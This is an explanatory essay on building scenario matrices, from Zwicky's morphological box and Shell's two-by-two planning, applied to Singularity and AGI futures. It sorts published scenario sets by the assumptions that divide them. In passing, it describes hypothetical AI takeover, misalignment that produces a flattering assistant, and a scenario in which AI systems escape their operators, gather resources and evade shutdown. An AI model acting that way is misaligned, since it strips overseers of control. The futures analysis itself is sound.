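# Scenario matrices for the Singularity and other futures: mapping assumptions and finding scenarios nobody has written

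## What a scenario matrix is and where the idea comes from

A scenario matrix is a table that sorts stories about the future by the assumptions on which they differ. Its builder phrases each assumption as a question, places each story according to its answers, and then looks for combinations of answers that no story has used. Nuclear analysts, oil companies and development agencies have all used versions of it. It helps most when people arguing about the future keep changing the subject, as they often do when arguing about the Singularity.

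The Singularity is a period in which greater-than-human intelligence or runaway technological progress transforms the world. The "or" in that definition can cause confusion, because people can argue about the Singularity without finding the assumption that divides them. Suppose one person says it will come in the 2040s, because computing power has followed a steady curve for decades and the curve reaches human level about then. Another replies that this is absurd, because nobody can say anything about a world run by minds smarter than ours. Both expect such minds to exist, and they aren't arguing over the date, since only one of them gave one. They disagree about whether anyone today can predict what happens after the Singularity.

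### Three schools, one word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the Singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose advocates include the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the future to bring only as much change as they have already lived through expect too little. The school's strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

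The event horizon school goes back to Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who coined the term "Singularity". Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, because you would have to be as smart as those minds, just as you must play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

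The statistician I. J. Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each led to only half of another, one initial improvement would produce two in total, including the first (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). At nine tenths, the total would be ten. Above one, the total has no limit, and progress continues until it reaches a physical barrier.

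Yudkowsky observed that the core claims of the three schools support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, using accelerating change to predict the year 2099 from today's curves contradicts both the event horizon school, which rules such predictions out, and the intelligence explosion school, which expects progress to outpace the old curve. The latter two schools are easier to reconcile, because an intelligence explosion could well lead to a world that nobody foresaw.

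The school labels also describe their proponents only loosely. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by his 1993 forecast that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The founder of the school of unpredictability was therefore willing to predict a date, though he doubted that anyone could foresee the world afterwards. A single school can also include several stories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the intelligence explosion by what AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or both of those and chip production. It is safer to ask what each story assumes than which school it belongs to.

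### Scenario, axis, answer, cell

A scenario describes one way the future could go, without predicting that it will. Here are three short examples. In "The familiar curve", machines overtake people over several decades, and life in 2070 looks much as careful observers had expected. In "The strange century", machines also overtake people slowly, but their institutions become so odd that no one in 2026 could have described them. In "The runaway laboratory", a system redesigns itself within weeks and then does things its makers never imagined.

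The three differ on whether machines overtake people gradually or suddenly, and on whether people today can foresee the world that follows. Each of these questions is an axis, and each possible answer is a value on that axis. A cell combines one value from each axis.

| | People today can foresee what follows | People today cannot foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines overtake people gradually** | The familiar curve | The strange century |
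| **Machines overtake people suddenly** | (empty) | The runaway laboratory |

The number of cells is the product of the number of answers to each question. Two questions with two answers each make four cells, and adding a third question with three answers makes twelve.

The lower left cell is an empty cell, meaning only that none of the collected scenarios falls in it. A chess player facing Deep Blue can't predict its next move but can still foresee who will win. Likewise, if the builders of a fast-rising AI had fixed its goals beforehand, they might know roughly where it would end up without knowing the route. On that argument the cell is consistent, though someone from the event horizon school might call the combination impossible. If a consistent cell also matters and nobody has written it up, it is a neglected cell. Deciding such cases requires a consistency check, which means going through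 pairs of answers and removing those that cannot both be true.

### Four pathways to a Singularity

In the same year as Yudkowsky's essay, the futurist Jamais Cascio reinterpreted an existing matrix in a talk at the Singularity Summit. The IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, published the text. The matrix came from *Metaverse Roadmap* (Smart, Cascio and Paffendorf, 2007), a study of immersive and networked technology over the following decade. One axis of the matrix runs from augmentation, which adds information or control to the physical world, to simulation, which offers a modelled world in its place. The other runs from intimate technologies, which concern the user's own identity and actions, to external ones, which concern the world around the user.

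Cascio told the Summit that the four resulting worlds could also be four pathways to a Singularity, because each would reward a different kind of AI.

| World | Cell | Example | What AI would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Worlds | Simulation, intimate | Second Life, World of Warcraft | Characters that pass for human players |
| Mirror Worlds | Simulation, external | Google Earth | An analyst for the flood of sensor data |
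| Augmented Reality | Augmentation, external | The name and reputation of a passer-by, shown as she waves | An agent that knows what to filter out |
| Lifelogging | Augmentation, intimate | A record of everything one says and does | A companion that files memories and learns to think like its owner |

Cascio said that none of these systems would have to be self-aware or able to modify itself, but that each could eventually lead to systems that were. He cared less about the engineering than about the people doing it. Software reflects the choices and biases of its makers, often without their noticing, and the first generation of intelligent machines would too. Trust therefore mattered in all four worlds. Any of them could become a dystopia if control over information, especially personal information, became very unequal. His remedy was to "open source" the Singularity and let millions of people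 inspect the software and help write it.

Openness varies within each of Cascio's four cells. Adding it as a third axis, open or closed, would turn the four worlds into eight. All four pathways share other assumptions, which therefore never show up as differences. In each pathway, for example, AI grows out of everyday media and consumer tools. A story in which a research laboratory builds the first such machine, without drawing on games, maps or diaries, has no place on this grid. A search for empty cells would not find it, because all four cells are full.

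The answers on these axes do not exclude one another, either, so the grid is better for sorting kinds of technology than for sorting rival futures. Smart and colleagues thought that all four worlds were already emerging, and Cascio (2007), in *Metaverse Roadmap Report*, called them four perspectives rather than wholly different worlds. The same person can play World of Warcraft in the evening and look up a street on Google Earth the next morning.

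### Zwicky's box

The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky, of the California Institute of Technology, was listing combinations long before anyone argued about the Singularity. Zwicky (1948), in his *Halley lecture* at Oxford, called his method "an orderly way of looking at things" and said it aimed to survey all the possible solutions of a large problem. The war had given him a reason to want such a method, because he said that not even the richest country could afford to experiment at random along every line of technical development. He credited the method with a series of working jet engines.

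The method is morphological analysis, in which you list a problem's dimensions and the values each can take, then examine the combinations. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, retell Zwicky's demonstration with telescopes. One dimension was whether the energy entering the telescope is greater than, about equal to or less than the energy its recording instrument absorbs. Two more were the recording device, such as a photographic plate or a photocell, and what happens to the light inside, such as reflection or refraction. With three values each, these dimensions alone give 27 kinds of telescope, most of which nobody has tried to build. By 1962 Zwicky had a table of propulsion systems with six dimensions and 576 combinations.

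Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, defines the resulting "morphological box" as a grid in which every cell holds one value from each dimension. In a scenario matrix, Zwicky's dimensions are the axes and his values are the answers. Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, concedes that people crossed variables in tables before Zwicky. Zwicky added scale, sometimes using forty or more dimensions, and the rule that one examines every cell before choosing any.

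Zwicky's colleague Jesse Greenstein (1974) recalled in *Fritz Zwicky* that Zwicky thought nature would have filled any box that was possible, and that scientists should go and look. By following gravitational collapse further than others dared, Zwicky arrived at "object Hades", which astronomers now call a black hole, and also at "pygmy stars", which do not exist. His belief was a good guide to where to search but unreliable evidence that something would be there. It is even weaker evidence about the future, because the universe is large enough to fill many boxes at once, while history will fill only one cell of a matrix whose answers exclude each other.

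People began using the method to build scenarios in the 1960s. Álvarez and Ritchey credit Theodore Taylor, a nuclear weapons designer who knew Zwicky's work and used the method at the Stanford Research Institute in 1967 to lay out nuclear threats from non-state groups.

### The two-by-two of corporate planning

Companies came to scenarios by a different route. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the practice from American planning for thermonuclear war, where the strategist Herman Kahn became known, to the corporations that adopted it in the late 1960s. By then, many corporate planners had lost faith in forecasts that mostly extended past trends.

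One of the companies was Royal Dutch/Shell. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) described an early trial at its French subsidiary, where he worked. France favoured its national oil companies, but membership of the European Community might force it to open the market. Natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, might be plentiful or scarce. Crossing the two uncertainties gave four scenarios. Berrett-Koehler's *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* dates this matrix to 1968, though Wack's own diagram is marked 1970. No notes survive on why he picked those two axes.

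Wack was not impressed with the result. He found that combining obvious uncertainties led to equally obvious strategies that conflicted with each other, so managers could do little with them. The next step was more useful. By studying how the uncertainties interacted, his team learned to separate what was open from what was already settled, just as heavy rain on the upper Ganges means there will be a flood downstream some days later. Several outcomes that had looked uncertain turned out to be impossible.

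The form spread anyway. In *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde (2023) credit this to Global Business Network, a consultancy founded by former Shell employees, and to managers in the 1980s who had little time and shrinking strategy budgets. A planning group lists the forces that affect its problem, sorts them into clusters and gives each important cluster two extreme but plausible outcomes. It then crosses the two most uncertain clusters and writes a story for each quadrant. For an imaginary firm that mines metals for car batteries, the axes might be sales of electric cars (20 million or 100 million) and the interest rate (minus 2 percent or 15 percent). The United Nations Development Programme still teaches the form, using the example of fast or slow adoption of technology crossed with high or low social cohesion. Its critics include Ramirez and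 Wilkinson (2014), who found in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* that practitioners interpret it in significantly different ways.

A scenario matrix takes its complete list of combinations from Zwicky, along with the freedom to use as many axes as the problem needs. Corporate planners contributed the practice of choosing axes by how much they matter and how uncertain they are, and of turning a cell into a story that someone can act on. Both Zwicky and the planners normally chose the axes first and then worked out the combinations. Someone building a matrix of Singularity scenarios can instead start with the stories, since many already exist, and derive the axes from them.

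### Why a matrix is not a forecast

A matrix lists which combinations of answers exist, but not how likely they are. *Metaverse Roadmap* contains both classifications and forecasts. Smart and colleagues asked invited experts what share of internet users in richer countries would use a 3D avatar every week by 2016 for something other than entertainment, and the experts' figure was 50 percent. That forecast could be checked in 2016, whereas no later data could disprove the statement that Mirror Worlds lies where simulation meets external technology.

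The four cells are not necessarily equally likely. Splitting "suddenly" into "within days" and "within months" would expand the small table above from four cells to six without changing anything in the world. Shell's planners kept probabilities out of their scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s. Derbyshire and colleagues explain that probabilities presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and that over a long horizon some outcomes are ones nobody has imagined. A matrix has the same problem, because its list is complete only for the questions its maker thought to ask.

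### Some axes from the debate about AI

Writers on advanced AI already have names for several of the questions on which their scenarios differ. Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how sudden it is. Its speed is a separate question from its cause, because a fast takeoff need not come from AI that improves itself, and self-improvement could begin gradually.

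A unipolar scenario has one dominant AI system or actor, and a multipolar scenario has several.

Misalignment means that an AI pursues something its makers do not want. In outer misalignment, they train it toward the wrong goal. For example, a company that wants an assistant to give honest advice rewards it for pleasing users, and gets a flatterer. In inner misalignment, the AI acquires a goal other than the one it was trained toward. For example, a program rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand edge of a game may simply learn to run to the right.

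## Collecting the scenarios

Deriving axes from existing stories starts with collecting the stories, which requires deciding what question the collection should answer, what period it covers, and what counts as one scenario.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It finds that some of the disagreement among forecasters comes from different definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A collector who asks for "AGI scenarios" without choosing between these could end up with stories set 69 years apart that seem to contradict each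 other. "How could AI systems take control away from people before 2040?" is a better question, because the collector can leave out the many stories that don't answer it.

The period a collection covers can change what a story is about. The scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) stop at 2030. In the slowest, "Slow Burn", progress slackens after 2028, but the report warns in a note on the following decade that a sudden breakthrough could still catch institutions off guard. This is a story about slow AI if the collection ends in 2030, but it might be about a fast takeoff that came late if the collection runs to 2045.

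### End states, paths and stories

An end state describes how things end up, a path describes how they develop, and a full story does both. *60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed list that its compiler posted online and then extended with readers' suggestions, mixes all three. "Human retirement", in which AI does all the work and everyone shares the proceeds, is an end state. "Slow take-off AI" is mostly a path. "US Government AI" is a tiny story in which the US government nationalises OpenAI and Anthropic, beats China to AGI and spreads American values through the universe.

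These entries are not mutually exclusive, since a slow takeoff could easily end in human retirement. Yet the compiler asks readers how much probability they put on each future, which makes sense only if no two can both come true. One reader called "Personal Assistant AI" close to 100 percent certain and four other entries borderline certain, then said it was very likely that people are not clever enough to build AGI at all. These ratings add up to far more than 100 percent, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive futures, but the reader was picturing one long, bumpy history that contained most of the list.

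This mixture causes problems when the builder places the scenarios in the matrix. "Human retirement", for example, doesn't specify whether takeoff was fast or slow. If the builder guesses, the matrix shows a cell as occupied although nobody has written that scenario. If the builder leaves a blank, a cell may look empty only because an author left out that detail.

A path with several endings causes the opposite problem. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five scenarios. In one of them, "The Plateau", the leading AI company bets everything on one enormous training run, which disappoints in one ending and succeeds in the other. Recorded as a single scenario, it would give two answers to the same question. The safest unit to record is one path with one ending. End states given without a path can go on a separate list, with "not specified" for whatever the author leaves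 out.

### Rules of inclusion

*60+ Possible Futures* includes any scenario that seems to have at least a 0.01 percent chance of happening and does not substantially overlap with an existing entry. The list now has 73 entries in eight categories.

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI, because people prevent it | 10 | A tax on catastrophic risk makes the research unaffordable |
| No AGI, because humanity dies out first | 3 | A supervolcano |
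| No AGI, because history takes another path | 4 | A catastrophe wipes out the idea of computation |
| No AGI, for strange or other reasons | 5 | AGI turns out to be impossible |
| AGI, and everyone dies | 8 | Competing AIs use up the resources people need |
| AGI, and life stays fairly normal | 23 | AI drafts policies and people vote on them |
| AGI, and humans become very different | 11 | Most people live as uploaded minds |
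| AGI, and something reshapes the universe | 9 | AI fixes the values of 2027 in place for ever |

Readers added "Powergrab with AI", in which a small group aligns the first AGI to its own interests and rules the world, and "Pious AI", in which the AI adopts a major religion. The compiler at first rejected "Transcendent AI", in which the AI withdraws into unknown physics, because it seemed too close to a scenario in which the AI leaves for a distant galaxy. The compiler added it after a second reader proposed something similar.

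The probability threshold barely limits the list, since as many as 10,000 mutually exclusive futures could each have a 0.01 percent chance, more than a hundred times the number listed. It also favours vague scenarios, because each added detail makes a story less likely. In one entry, aliens melt every computer into green goo and write a warning in the night sky. That exact event surely has less than a one in ten thousand chance, though the broader scenario that something outside humanity stops us might meet the threshold.

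The overlap rule matters more, and the compiler applies it unevenly. Two entries describe an AI that turns everyone into paperclips, and they differ only in whether the AI is conscious enough to enjoy them. A collector building a matrix can use a stricter test and separate two stories only if they differ on an assumption that bears on the collection's question. The two paperclip stories would count as one if the question is who ends up in control, but as two if it is whether anything of value survives.

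### Two sets written for policymakers

The Government Office for Science published its five worlds in June 2026. It scores each from 1 to 5 on six "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that are important and hard to predict.

| World | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
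| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The method dates from 2023, when the office drew on more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Checking the outcomes against one another reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the new edition, the office made job displacement a separate axis and rewrote every scenario, but four of the five are still based on earlier ones.

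The office leaves out likelihoods and any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against each world. The scales cover only what the office considers plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond that of mid-2026, so no world has AI standing still. No world combines top capability with good security either. The earlier scenario closest to Take-Off scored 4 for safety, but the office cut this to 1 while merging it with another story about AI that escapes control. The office argues that safety measures tend to lag behind capability. That makes secure, very capable AI less likely by 2030, but a reader who treated these five worlds as the full range of possibilities would miss it.

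The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors and kept nine, each worded so that the answer is yes or no:

- AI agents can do routine office work.
- AI makes AI research at least three times faster.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers can align AI too advanced for people to check.
- The best US developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one.
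- One developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else.
- Anyone can download a very powerful model.
- The US and China run rival state-backed AI projects.
- At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, China and the EU, restrict dangerous AI development by a binding agreement.

Özcan and colleagues started with nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations. They threw out those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten narratives. Twenty outside experts with no direct ties to industry commented on the drafts. The team had assumed, for example, that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but reviewers suggested a long standoff, so that scenario now has both endings. The team arranges the five final scenarios (The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) by how fast AI progresses and how few developers control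 it.

The team wanted the nine factors to be as causally independent as possible, so it dropped job losses, a consequence of other factors, and a sudden takeoff, a cause of other factors. The Government Office for Science made job displacement a separate axis. This was also reasonable, because the Office was writing for every government department, including those that deal with unemployment.

The Centre for Future Generations also gives no likelihoods and says little about particular industries. More importantly for finding neglected cells, the team dropped the combination of powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse gives policymakers more to prepare for. A milder version appears in "A Bright Winter", the ending of The Plateau in which the training run disappoints. In that ending, open models keep prices low and no catastrophe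 follows, but AI has also stopped getting much stronger.

### How a collection becomes biased

Some stories enter a collection more than once under different titles. In the Centre's typical arms-race narrative, AI automates AI research, the US holds a slim lead over China, and no treaty restrains either country. Take-Off, in the British set, has the same three features. A collector who counts titles will count two scenarios, and may take the repetition as a sign that this future is especially likely.

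Authors also borrow from one another. The Centre's team was influenced early on by a 2021 story by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later commented on its drafts, and it based some upper limits on computing power on AI 2027, a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Sarma and colleagues also thank Kokotajlo for feedback. When Yitz (2022), in *List of concrete hypotheticals for AI takeover?*, asked an online forum for detailed stories of AI disaster, Kokotajlo was one of the three people who answered. Another had been writing such a story that day, and Yitz suspected that the two of them had the same inspiration. This borrowing is understandable in a small field, but it makes agreement between two of these sources weaker evidence than agreement between sources that developed their ideas independently.

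Scenario collections tend to leave out dull and pleasant futures. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. This suits a defence ministry, but a collector who follows it will have few stories in which things go tolerably well, and some cells in the matrix will be empty only because writers had other priorities. The Government Office for Science added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 partly to balance risks with opportunities. *60+ Possible Futures* does better, since people survive in 43 of its 51 futures with AGI, though most of these get only two or three sentences.

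The US National Planning Scenarios show how a lopsided collection can skew the planning based on it. After the attacks of September 2001, the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 scenarios, which the Department of Homeland Security used to work out what police, fire crews and hospitals should be able to do. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Homeland Security* (2005) that 12 of the 15 were terrorist attacks. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council had left out events for which the country already had a well-tested response, and events that would require no capabilities beyond those needed for the chosen 15. This excluded floods, the nation's most frequent natural disaster, as well as industrial and transport accidents. Some state and local officials questioned whether so many attacks were a sound basis for planning.

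Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this choice skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism. The auditors' figures only partly support them. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities would serve in any kind of emergency, because a bombed building and a collapsed one need much the same rescuers. The skew was in prevention, where all five capabilities concerned only terrorism. GAO's explanation was that nobody can prevent a hurricane. But people can prevent chemical spills and train crashes, which the council had left out. Under current US law (*Title 6, §745*), planning scenarios are to reflect the relative risk of all hazards and be the fewest needed for the job.

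Mengesha and colleagues propose a different safeguard for collecting scenarios of AI crises. They declare three yes-or-no axes for each type of crisis before collecting scenarios, then look for one scenario for each of the eight combinations. If several fit, they keep the most severe. This makes the collection more varied and its bias easy to inspect, but it can't reveal an axis that nobody declared, and the preference for severity again removes mild outcomes. When the team compared its scenarios with the five British worlds, each scenario fitted at least two worlds, but most were closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn. Someone deriving axes from stories should collect the stories first, then use a comparison like this to see which kinds of future are scarce.

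### A record for each scenario

Every scenario needs the same short record, written while the source is still open. The example is A Bright Winter.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Author, title and place in the document | Özcan and colleagues, first ending of The Plateau |
| Date | Publication date, and the period the story covers | July 2025; mid-2025 to 2029 |
| Claim | The path and the ending, in a sentence or two | A huge training run disappoints, investment collapses, and AI settles down as a cheap everyday tool |
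| Stated assumptions | What the author openly takes for granted | Good training data run out; agents fail at long tasks; adoption takes years; funding dries up |
| Unstated assumptions | What the story needs but never argues for | AI this limited stays under human control |

Recording exactly where in a document each score appears is worth the trouble, because a document can give two scores for the same item. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution and access in the main text but 2 in an annex.

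The last field is the hardest to fill in, because a collector who shares an assumption with the author won't notice it. It helps to compare the story with one that starts from similar premises but turns out differently. AI progress slows in both A Bright Winter and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier some systems escape their operators, gather resources and evade shutdown. The comparison shows that the calm in A Bright Winter depends on the assumption that people keep control of their AI systems. Entries in this field are the collector's own interpretation, so they should stay separate from what the author wrote.

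### When to stop

People will always write more stories, so a collector can't gather them all, but new assumptions become rare as the collection grows. Once it includes "US Government AI", adding "Chinese Government AI" changes only which country wins. "Pious AI" adds a new possibility, that a machine takes its values from a religion.

A workable rule is to collect scenarios in batches of ten and stop when two batches in a row add no new assumptions or new answers to old questions. At least one of those two batches must come from people with no ties to the earlier authors, because writers who read one another could repeat the same assumptions and end the search early. The numbers are arbitrary, and a collector with little time could use batches of five.

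The rule applies to collecting scenarios, and cutting them to a handful for readers or raters can come later. That cut may have to be severe, because Mengesha and colleagues have 65 government capabilities to rate against 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs for a single rater. They also recommend agreeing in advance on which events would be reason to reopen a collection, because the National Planning Scenarios kept shaping American preparations long after the threats had changed.

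## Finding the assumptions that separate scenarios and wording them as questions

Once the scenarios are collected, the builder can look for the questions that separate them. The builder picks two scenarios, asks what would have to change in one to turn it into the other, and writes that change down as a question. They then record the answer for every other scenario and repeat the process with another pair, gradually building a row of answers for each scenario.

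### From a pair of stories to a question

Two pieces published in April 2025 make a good first pair. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes AI radically transforming the world within a decade. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected gradual improvement like that from earlier technologies. Later that year the two groups discussed their differences in a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo's side expects progress to be continuous but to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Without that acceleration, their future would look much more like Narayanan and Kapoor's. This suggests the question "Does AI speed up AI research enough to make progress accelerate sharply?"

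The answer is yes for Take-Off in the British set and no for A Bright Winter. It is "not specified" for "Human retirement", which has no path. If the original two stories would still differ after the change, they also differ on another assumption, which needs its own question. For example, progress might accelerate in the laboratories while hospitals and law firms take decades to use it. The builder would then also ask whether people put new AI to work about as fast as it appears.

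It helps to show the wording to someone from each camp, because people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another, as *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns.

The psychologist George Kelly used a similar technique to learn how his clients saw the people in their lives. In an example from the George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods*, a client compares her mother, her father and herself, and says that she and her mother trust people while her father suspects their motives. "Trusting or suspicious" becomes a dimension, and the client rates everyone else on it. Fifteen dimensions and ten people make a grid of 150 ratings.

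Kelly used three people at a time because he thought a concept was useful only to someone who also had in mind something it did not fit, as Science-Education-Research's *Construct repertory test (The method of triads)* explains. Using a third scenario also helps filter out minor differences. Any two stories differ in countless details, such as the name of the company that builds the AI, but a difference is probably more than a detail if a third story falls clearly on one side of it.

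The wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* shows what the rows can look like. It covers five views of takeoff, including those of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects a large collection of AI services rather than a single dominant agent. The table's compiler added the question marks.

| View | Does the world change a lot before AI reaches a critical level? | Is there an intelligence explosion? | Does one project suddenly have far better AI than everyone else combined? | Does one project gain a decisive advantage? |
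|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo's scenarios | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson's slow takeoff | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler's AI services | Yes | No? | No | No? |

The compiler notes that Kokotajlo's row needs splitting because he has several scenarios in mind. The rows for Hanson and Drexler are the same except for one question mark. When two rows match, either the scenarios are the same or the matrix is missing a question that would separate them. A builder who thinks Hanson's and Drexler's scenarios differ has to compare them again, perhaps starting from the compiler's remark that Drexler's services improve one another without any single AI improving itself.

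### Testing the question

A question is useful only if it has an answer in every scenario. "After AI automates AI research, does progress accelerate sharply?" would have no answer in A Bright Winter, where AI never automates AI research. The wording above avoids this problem by asking whether AI causes a sharp acceleration at all.

Rewording doesn't always work. The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for strong AI*, breaks experts' visions of the future into six nested questions, beginning with whether a superintelligent machine can be built. For anyone who answers no, the question of how such a machine would treat us doesn't arise. A grid therefore needs "does not arise" as an extra answer, separate from "not specified", which means that the author could have answered but didn't.

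The answers must also exclude one another. Martin Frické (2016), in *Logical division*, sets out the traditional rules for dividing a class into smaller ones. He gives the example of dividing magazines into scientific, literary and mathematical, which fails because mathematical magazines are also scientific. "Does one AI take over, or many?" has a similar problem, because a story about ten thousand copies of the same system could fit either answer. *Paths to failure* counts AIs as one if they pursue the same goal, so the copies are a single AI.

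Answers often overlap because the question combines two questions. Frické's example is a list of men that includes Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists, in which a French artist belongs in two places. "Is the first AGI built by a government, a company or a team working in secret?" has the same fault, because a government or company team could also work in secret.

The answers to each question should also cover every scenario. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* sorts scenarios with two questions, about speed and control, and both leave gaps. On speed, "fast" means that AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards general-purpose agents, and "gradual" means that progress levels off and narrower systems take over. A future in which human researchers reach general-purpose agents through thirty years of steady work fits neither answer. The control question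 allows for one dominant actor or several competing ones, but not several that cooperate. Frické mentions the usual remedy, an extra answer for "everything else". If many scenarios end up there, the builder should look for a more specific answer that they share.

The question should also concern a cause. In *What is a conceptual hierarchy?*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman observed that people often notice a disagreement near the end of the story, although it comes from very different ideas of how the world works. "Does humanity survive?" groups a supervolcano with an AI that turns everyone into paperclips, which doesn't help anyone prevent either. The ending still belongs in the scenario's record, so the builder can check which causes lead to it. What counts as a cause depends on the collection's subject. An arms race is an outcome in a study of diplomacy but may be a cause in a study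 of AI takeover.

Finally, a question should not repeat another. In the takeoff table, the first and third questions have opposite answers in every row, so the third separates no scenarios that the first hasn't already separated. They could still be different questions. Frické asks readers to imagine a world in which every red object is round and every round object is red. Red and round would still be different properties, because one could imagine a red cube. Similarly, one can imagine a story in which gradually improving AI changes the world for twenty years and then one laboratory discovers something that puts it far ahead of everyone else. The two questions are therefore different, and the collection lacks such a story.

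The compiler was more worried about the third and fourth questions, because a project with a decisive advantage could probably create a sudden lead soon afterwards. The suggested replacement for the third, "If there is a decisive advantage, did it come from a sudden lead?", removes some of the repetition but has no answer for three of the five views.

### Wei Dai's outline of survivable Singularities

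In 2011 the computer engineer Wei Dai posted an outline of Singularity scenarios that are not completely disastrous. He imagined looking at futures in which humanity or its values had survived, and working backwards to see how. His top question was whether uploads (human minds copied into computers), amplified human intelligence, or AI that programmers code from scratch would come first. The branch for amplification includes drugs, brain-computer interfaces, gradual genetic enhancement and cloning a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann.

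Dai marked four entries as added later:

- Uploads take over the world as a "superorganism", and then nothing much changes.
- Uploads compete, and a single power later emerges.
- Uploads compete, and an AI intelligence explosion follows.
- Amplified intelligence and AI develop together.

The second and third came from a commenter who pointed out that competition among uploads could lead to either. Both concern what happens after the first breakthrough, as does a line already in the outline about whether uploads or coded AI follow amplification. The question "What comes first?" therefore covers only the start of each scenario.

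Dai made the last addition after a commenter objected to treating amplification and AI as alternatives. The commenter thought the two were complementary, since people already use machines to make up for their own weaknesses. Dai replied that one could still come before the other. He proposed checking when pure machine intelligences overtake augmented humans in total intelligence, power and wealth. If people are well above today's level by then, amplification came first. The commenter doubted that anyone could identify such a moment, because most of the amplification would consist of machines, and a human with a robot army is not very different from a robot army. Dai kept his three categories and added a fourth for cases too close to call.

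The objection was good, and the fourth category only partly meets it, because it still depends on deciding what counts as a tie. It would work better to ask separately whether people become much more intelligent before machines overtake them and whether those machines began as uploads or as code. These questions still work if amplification and AI develop side by side, though the builder has to define "overtake".

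The branch for coded AI has a different problem. Its entries look like alternatives, but they answer four different questions.

| Question | Answers in the outline | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the project? | An international body, a nation, a large corporation or a small organisation | 4 |
| How secret is it? | Anything from totally open to totally secret; only the two poles count here | 2 |
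| Why does it turn out well? | By plan: the makers write the AI's values by hand, give it a method for working out what people would want, or teach it to do philosophy. Without a plan: morality is objective, values converge, AIs bargain with minds they never meet, or competing AIs find it pays to respect human property | 7 |
| How does takeoff happen? | Many projects advance in competition, or one shoots ahead by itself | 2 |

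Any real project would have an answer to all four questions. Frické describes a jeweller who sorts rings by price and also by gemstone, so each ring has a place in both systems. Dai's branch works the same way, so its 15 answers combine into 4 × 2 × 7 × 2 = 112 cells.

The questions need to stay separate because a slow takeoff does not by itself explain a good ending. In the comments, one reader suggested that people might survive because of some limit on how fast an AI can improve itself. Another asked whether the AI would still become superintelligent eventually, in which case something else would have to stop it from destroying us.

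Laying the branch out as a grid also shows that the first question applies elsewhere. Dai noted in brackets that cloning von Neumann would probably be a government project and genetic enhancement would probably be left to the market. The grid has 112 cells before any consistency check, and some look doubtful. Eight cells combine one AI that has shot ahead of all the others with safety that relies on AIs respecting human property. That route to safety may not work there if AIs respect human property only because they have rivals.

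### How many questions it takes to tell scenarios apart

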